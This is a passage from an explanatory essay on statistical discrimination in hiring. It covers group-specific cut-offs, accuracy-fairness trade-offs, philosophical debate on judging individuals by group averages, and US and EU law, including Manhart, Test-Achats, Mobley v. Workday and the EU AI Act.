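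Hiding group membership while keeping the individual evidence has a better record. Prince and Schwarcz cite the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, who found that orchestras selected more women when musicians auditioned out of sight. The judges could still hear how well each person played, so they had little need to infer it from anything else.

### Separate cut-offs

An employer can also keep the prediction algorithm as it is and change the rule that turns its predictions into decisions. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) recommend this in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* for a decision-maker that cares about fairness as well as performance, such as a government agency that hires its own staff.

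In their model, the agency's concern for fairness should not affect how it trains the algorithm. It should use every feature that helps predict the outcome, including group membership, because discarding information can only worsen the ranking of people within each group. If the agency wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group, it can set a lower cut-off for that group and still pick its strongest members.

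The next table applies this to the aptitude test example. The employer knows everyone's group and has places for 29% of all applicants. The last two columns give the chance that someone with a skill of 70 gets hired.

| Hiring rule | Share of Blue hired | Share of Green hired | Average skill of hires | Chance at skill 70, Blue | Chance at skill 70, Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate required | 50% | 8% | 65.3 | 84% | 50% |
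| Same test score required | 41% | 17% | 64.9 | 75% | 75% |
| Green rate four-fifths of Blue rate | 32% | 26% | 63.9 | 63% | 86% |
| Same share of each group | 29% | 29% | 63.4 | 58% | 89% |

Giving equally skilled people the same chance lowers average skill by 0.4 points, while hiring equal shares lowers it by 1.9. Equal shares also reverse the original disadvantage, giving an able Green applicant a much better chance than an equally able Blue one. The four-fifths rule comes from American guidelines on employee selection, which treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact. Emelianov and colleagues showed that equal shares could raise the quality of hires compared with ranking by raw score if the groups had the same average skill and differed only in how noisy their scores were.

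When the test score is the only feature, leaving out the group produces the same hires as separate cut-offs of about 62 for Blue estimates and 57 for Green ones. The two policies differ when address is also an input. To get an estimate of 60 from the group-blind model, a Green applicant then needs a score of about 67 in the east but only 62 in the west, although address does not predict skill within the group. Separate cut-offs on estimates that use the group would require the same score from Green applicants in both areas.

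Rambachan and colleagues extend their argument to biased labels. If supervisors rated Green recruits 5 points too low, the agency could keep the ratings and lower the Green cut-off by 5 points, but it would have to know the size of the error. If supervisors underrated only some Green recruits, the ranking within the group would also be wrong, and lowering the cut-off for the whole group would not correct it.

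Private employers may not share the regulator's aims, and some may be prejudiced. Rambachan and colleagues assume that groups do not differ in productivity once the observed features are known, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination. Under these assumptions, it makes sense for a regulator that cannot inspect firms' algorithms to restrict their inputs. Allowing more features makes unprejudiced firms' predictions more accurate, but it also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen out a group.

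In the model, those restrictions become unnecessary if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see which features predict productivity and require prejudiced firms to use the same rule as unprejudiced ones, which eliminates discrimination. Most companies do not accept nearly this much disclosure. American mortgage lenders must already report applicants' race, gender and income along with loan decisions, but Prince and Schwarcz note that outcome data can reveal a disparity without showing its cause.

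Separate cut-offs require the employer to know each applicant's group and treat people differently because of it, which may be illegal. They can also weaken people's incentive to train, as in Coate and Loury's model.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

Escudé and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura that considers accuracy and fairness together. Accuracy here means higher average pay for both groups, because firms place people in better-suited jobs, and fairness means a smaller pay gap. Some policies are worse on both counts than an available alternative. The rest form a frontier, where more fairness requires giving up some accuracy.

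The aptitude test example has a similar frontier if fairness means a small gap between the average estimates of equally skilled Blue and Green applicants.

| How the employer makes the estimate | Gap at equal skill | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 5 | 50 |
| Score, with half the usual weight on group | 2.5 | 51.4 |
| Score and address, no group | 1.7 | 53.7 |
| Score only | 0 | 55.6 |
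| Pope and Sydnor's method | 0 | 56.3 |

Reducing the gap adds little error at first. Halving it adds 1.4 to the average squared error, while closing it completely adds 5.6. The group-blind model with the address is not on the frontier, because an employer who openly gave group membership a third of its usual weight could have the same 1.7-point gap with an error of 52.5. That employer would not need to guess people's groups from where they live. Pope and Sydnor's method is also slightly off the frontier here, because it reduces the weight on the test score, which was not causing any gap between equally skilled people.

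If the employer instead defined fairness only as equally accurate estimates for both groups, it would have no reason to leave out group membership, because the average squared error is the same for Blue and Green applicants in every row of the table.

With more reliable evidence, closing the gap between groups adds less error. With four tests, an employer who considers group membership has a gap of 2 points and an average squared error of 20. Using only the scores closes the gap and raises the error to 20.8. Better use of existing evidence can have a similar effect. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an analysis of bail decisions in New York in which an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. In principle, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would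 have benefited most.

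## Whether accurate group inference wrongs the individual or breaks the law

Suppose an employer knows each group's true average skill, keeps accurate records and weights every test score correctly. An applicant with a skill of 70 still gets an average estimate of 65 if they are Blue and 60 if they are Green. Philosophers disagree about whether the Green applicant has a complaint against this employer. Courts in the United States and the European Union have ruled against pension or insurance terms based on accurate generalisations about sex.

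### The claim to be judged as an individual

The Green applicant may have studied as hard as a Blue applicant and earned the same score. The employer rates the Green applicant 5 points lower because of other Green people's performance, which the applicant did not cause and cannot change. In the 1970s the economists Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius called this discrimination. Aigner and Cain quote them as applying the word to anyone who treats each member of a group as having the group's average characteristics, even if the average is accurate.

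The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson developed a more precise version of the claim in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). People shape their own lives through their choices, and Eidelson thinks others owe them respect for that. On his account, anyone who judges a person should give reasonable weight to evidence of that person's past choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available, and should not treat the person's future choices as settled by what similar people usually do. A recruiter who sees that a young man has kept the same job for six years, but marks him down as unreliable because young men often quit, fails the first requirement.

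An employer who reads each application carefully, and uses the group average only to fill in what the application leaves uncertain, may meet both of Eidelson's conditions. So his account condemns employers who neglect individual evidence, but it does not clearly condemn Phelps's employer, who uses all the evidence available.

Critics reply that every prediction generalises. The economist Michael Piore had called it discrimination to reject candidates for lacking traits that merely correlate with good performance. Aigner and Cain answered that if the employer's rule is right on average, the charge amounts to saying that the employer, like everyone else, lacks perfect knowledge. They also doubted that an age or a test score is a person's "own" characteristic, and asked whether statistical discrimination ends only when an employer knows every relevant fact about a person, in which case nobody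 could avoid it.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of the book's cases is the rule that then made American airline pilots retire at 60, although many people of 60 can fly safely. Testing each pilot's health, which looks fairer, also relies on generalisation, though a better one than age. A doctor who grounds a pilot because of a heart scan is relying on what happened to other people with similar scans, most of whom may never have had a heart attack at work.

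In "We Are All Different" (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available, which may include their group. On that view, an employer who ignores group membership could be treating applicants less as individuals. In the aptitude test example, leaving out the group made the estimates less accurate.

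This reply refutes the idea that scores are individual evidence and group averages are not. Generalisations can still differ morally, and Schauer thinks they do. He argues that people tend to give race and sex more weight than the evidence supports, and that this can justify forbidding their use even when they carry some information.

### Unjust causes, repeated burdens and missing evidence

One remaining objection concerns why the groups differ. Deborah Hellman, another legal philosopher, argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. If Green people average 50 because discrimination left them with worse schools, an employer who counts that average against Green applicants extends the harm to their working lives.

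Taken alone, this argument applies to far more than statistical discrimination. An employer who measured skill perfectly and hired on nothing else would also pass on the effects of bad schooling. But using the group average adds another unfairness. A Green applicant with a skill of 70 either escaped the effects of the bad schools or overcame them, yet the employer still rates that applicant lower because of the damage the schools did to other people.

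Another complaint is that the errors keep falling on the same people. Bad luck on a test usually evens out over several applications, but group membership stays the same. Suppose five employers each require an estimated skill of 60 and each give their own test. Each employer has a 16% chance of rejecting a Blue applicant with a skill of 70, and a 50% chance of rejecting a Green applicant with the same skill. The chance that all five reject the applicant is about 0.01% for the Blue applicant and 3% for the Green one.

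If all five employers buy the same score from one company, a single unlucky score leads all five to reject the applicant. The chance of this is 16% for the Blue applicant and 50% for the Green one. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one employer's arbitrary decision may wrong nobody, but that widespread use of the same algorithm can shut a person out of much of the labour market for no good reason.

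The third complaint is that the employer could have found out more. With four tests instead of one, the Green applicant's chance of being hired rises from 50% to 93%, and the Blue applicant's from 84% to 98%. But the employer benefits less from testing Green applicants further. The three extra tests raise the skill it gains above the bar of 60 by an average of 0.75 points per Blue applicant but only 0.34 per Green applicant, because fewer Green applicants are near or above the bar. An employer that pays for tests only when they are worth the money may therefore gather least evidence about the group whose able members need it most. Schauer's reply does not answer this complaint, because people who make it accept that the employer must generalise and want it to use a better generalisation at a reasonable price.

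### Judging decisions by their effects on welfare

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects to how most of this debate defines fairness. A profit-maximising employer hires everyone whose expected productivity, given all the features it can observe, exceeds the wage. Under many definitions of bias, Kasy argues, an employer is biased only if it departs from this rule. Phelps's employer never does, so it counts as fair under those definitions whatever happens to Green applicants.

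Kasy gives two invented examples. In the first, a company uses a model to choose whom to promote. The model passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the model is unbiased because it maximises profit. In the second, a university predicts applicants' grades and sets different cut-offs for different groups, to partly correct for the shortage of minority students. An auditor calls this biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently. Under the usual definitions of fairness, the company's decisions are therefore fair and the university's are unfair.

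Kasy would ask instead how a decision rule changes the welfare of the people it is applied to, giving most weight to those who are worse off. Suppose a job pays $60,000, and one applicant would otherwise earn $40,000 and another $20,000. If each doubling of income adds equally to welfare, the job is worth about 2.7 times as much to the second applicant as to the first. A decision-maker who cared about welfare might hire the second applicant even if the first were slightly more productive.

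This approach suits an employment service or a public university better than a private firm, which rarely knows what its applicants would otherwise earn and has little reason to care. People also disagree about how much extra weight the worse-off should get. A supporter of Eidelson could add that the approach misses the individual's complaint, since it implies that the able Green applicant has no complaint if the rejection helped someone poorer. Kasy still thinks studying bias is useful, because bias is one of the mechanisms that make welfare unequal and policy can intervene on it.

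### What happens when managers learn the theory

Economics courses often present statistical discrimination as rational and common. In a 2020 experiment summarised by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, the sociologist András Tilcsik tested whether this teaching affects how people hire. About 2,500 Americans with managerial experience read one of four texts, based on textbooks and other accessible accounts. The texts covered statistical discrimination, statistical discrimination with a critical commentary, taste-based discrimination, or an unrelated subject. Participants then chose four of ten candidates based on their first names, universities, subjects, grades and work experience.

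In the control groups, the average team had two men and two women. Among people who had read about statistical discrimination without the critical commentary, teams were 55% men and 45% women, or one fewer woman in every five teams. These readers also rated stereotypes as more accurate and stereotyping as more acceptable. The commentary reduced all these effects.

The participants chose imaginary candidates soon after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes real hiring. But the texts didn't need to give new facts about men's and women's productivity to make readers trust their existing beliefs more. A defence of accurate group inference can therefore encourage inaccurate inference, which gives some support to Schauer's worry about overuse.

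### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination in American employment law, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. The plaintiff has to show intent, and showing that the employer knew a policy hurt one group is not enough. But intent does not require hostility. An employer that puts sex into a pay formula treats people differently because of their sex, even if it only wants an accurate forecast.

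Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

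In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would serve its purpose. This last step gives the complaint about missing evidence a legal basis.

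Accuracy therefore matters a great deal in a disparate-impact case, because proof that a test predicts performance is central to the employer's defence. Accuracy is generally no defence to disparate treatment. Title VII makes a narrow exception for jobs that truly require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but not for race. An employer whose model uses applicants' sex as an input risks a disparate-treatment claim even if the model is well calibrated. If the model uses addresses instead, the likelier claim is disparate impact, unless the employer chose addresses to screen out a group. Title VII also forbids employers to set different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, which rules out one of the remedies discussed earlier.

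### Pensions in Los Angeles

The leading American case on accurate generalisations is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1978. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. It paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department required them to contribute 14.84% more of their pay than comparable men.

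Both sides agreed that the generalisation was true, but the Court still found the practice unlawful. Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", and many women die earlier than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and got no extra benefit in return when she retired.

The department answered that women as a class lost nothing, because they paid more and received more. By Aigner and Cain's group-average standard, the department did not discriminate. The Court held that fairness to women as a class did not defeat the claim of each woman whose pay the department had reduced because of her sex. The department also said it was charging for long life, not sex, but sex was the only thing it had used to predict how long an employee would live.

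The Court acknowledged that equal contributions meant men would subsidise women's pensions, but replied that group insurance always works this way. Unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones, for example, and only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. It also noted that much of the difference in life expectancy might come from men's heavier smoking.

*Manhart* is a hard case for anyone who thinks the wrong lies in failing to look for individual evidence. If a job requires height, an employer can measure each applicant, but the department could not have tested which women would die young. It had to generalise whatever it did, since charging everyone the same also relies on an average. The ruling is better understood as a decision about which groups an employer may use to generalise than as a demand for accurate individual predictions.

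The Court limited the effects of its decision. It refused refunds of past contributions, because pension managers could reasonably have thought the practice lawful and large unexpected bills might damage pension funds. It also left employers free to set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy whatever pension they could get on the open market. Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the US Supreme Court (1983) ruled against an employer that offered its staff a choice of pension companies, all of which paid women less per month than men for the same contributions.

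### Insurance in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services barred insurers from setting different premiums or benefits based on sex in contracts made after 21 December 2007. But it let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made an exception for life insurance. Two individuals and a consumer organisation challenged the Belgian law, and their challenge led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011).

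Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the judges, argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for habits and living conditions that are harder to check. The judges ruled on the narrower ground that an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of unisex premiums. They declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012, which gave insurers time to adjust.

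The two courts reached similar results for different reasons. The American judges held that a true generalisation about a sex cannot justify treating an individual worse, while the European judges objected to a permanent exception to a rule that the EU's legislators had already adopted. Which sex benefited from unisex pricing depended on the product, because women had typically received smaller annuities than men for the same money but had paid less for car insurance.

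The ruling left insurers free to use other features that correlate with sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to charge more for cars with powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, because engine size affects the risk itself. Insurers may not charge by the driver's height or body weight, because that would mainly be charging by sex. This is the same distinction as between a feature's own weight (β) and the weight it absorbs from an omitted group, and insurers with hundreds of features would find it just as hard to apply.

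### Why the law treats age differently

The 2004 directive covers only sex, so it does not stop an insurer from charging a driver of 20 more than one of 50. EU law also allows employers to treat people differently by age if the means are proportionate to a legitimate aim. It has no similar general exception for direct discrimination by race or sex. The American Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 and over. An employer facing a disparate impact claim under that act needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity.

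A common justification for age-based rules is that they even out over a lifetime. Someone who pays more for car insurance at 20 will usually pay less at 50, whereas a woman whose employer deducts more for her pension pays more throughout her career. The argument is weaker in hiring. A jobseeker of 58 may have benefited decades ago from employers' preference for younger workers, but has little time left to recover from a long spell without work.

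American law also permits proxies for age more readily. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he qualified for a pension based on years of service. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age, even though the two usually rise together. An employer commits disparate treatment only if age itself motivated the decision.

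### Mobley v. Workday

No American court has yet decided whether a widely used hiring algorithm has an unlawful disparate impact. The closest case is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, filed in February 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

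In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She found it plausible that the software could infer Mobley's race and age from his CV, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. But she found that he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

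Workday argued that it only supplies software and is not an employer. Lin replied that federal law also covers an employer's agents, and that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it the work of rejecting applicants or choosing who advances. She contrasted this with the maker of a spreadsheet, who would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth. Lin also gave the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers could be liable, she reasoned, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know about it.

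In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, then reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Lin held that the applicants could try to prove together that such a system disadvantages older people, even though they had different qualifications and applied to different employers.

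In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring impact claims under the age discrimination act, according to HR Dive (2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have decided the opposite, so her ruling could be reversed on appeal. In June she allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She did not decide whether the theory is sound. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out that Workday had disputed only whether the plaintiff could add the claim at that stage.

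On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so may reproduce past bias, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected traits. That would help against a disparate treatment claim but would not settle a disparate impact claim, because a model that isn't given group membership can still reproduce much of the gap between groups.

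Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence the features ever scored most of those who joined. Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

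If that comparison is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. But employers everywhere commonly reject applicants or never reply, and people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of applicants. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age, with and without the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the case contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

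### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and tells agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 remain law. Private plaintiffs can still sue under them, as Mobley's case shows.

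The order therefore mainly affects who brings cases. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before the order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had not itself sued over an employer's use of AI. It had filed a brief supporting Mobley, though. Without the agency, applicants have to bring cases themselves, but they often don't know that software has screened them and can't see other applicants' results. Lin still relied partly on the agency's long-standing interpretation when she ruled in March 2026 that the age discrimination act protects applicants.

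### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring systems before anyone proves discrimination. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The same category covers systems used to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor their performance. Developers must examine their training data for biases, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

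The EU AI Act does not ban accurate inferences about groups, and EU discrimination law still applies alongside it. The Act addresses the problem of missing data by allowing developers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive information such as ethnicity or health when they need it to detect and correct bias.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to employment systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether the duties already bind employers depends on the outcome of that proposal.

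Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, to infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidance extends the ban to job candidates, so an employer may not use software that judges from a video interview whether a candidate is nervous or enthusiastic. A model that estimates conscientiousness from a photograph appears to fall outside the ban because it infers a lasting trait rather than an emotion, but using it to select candidates would make it a high-risk system.
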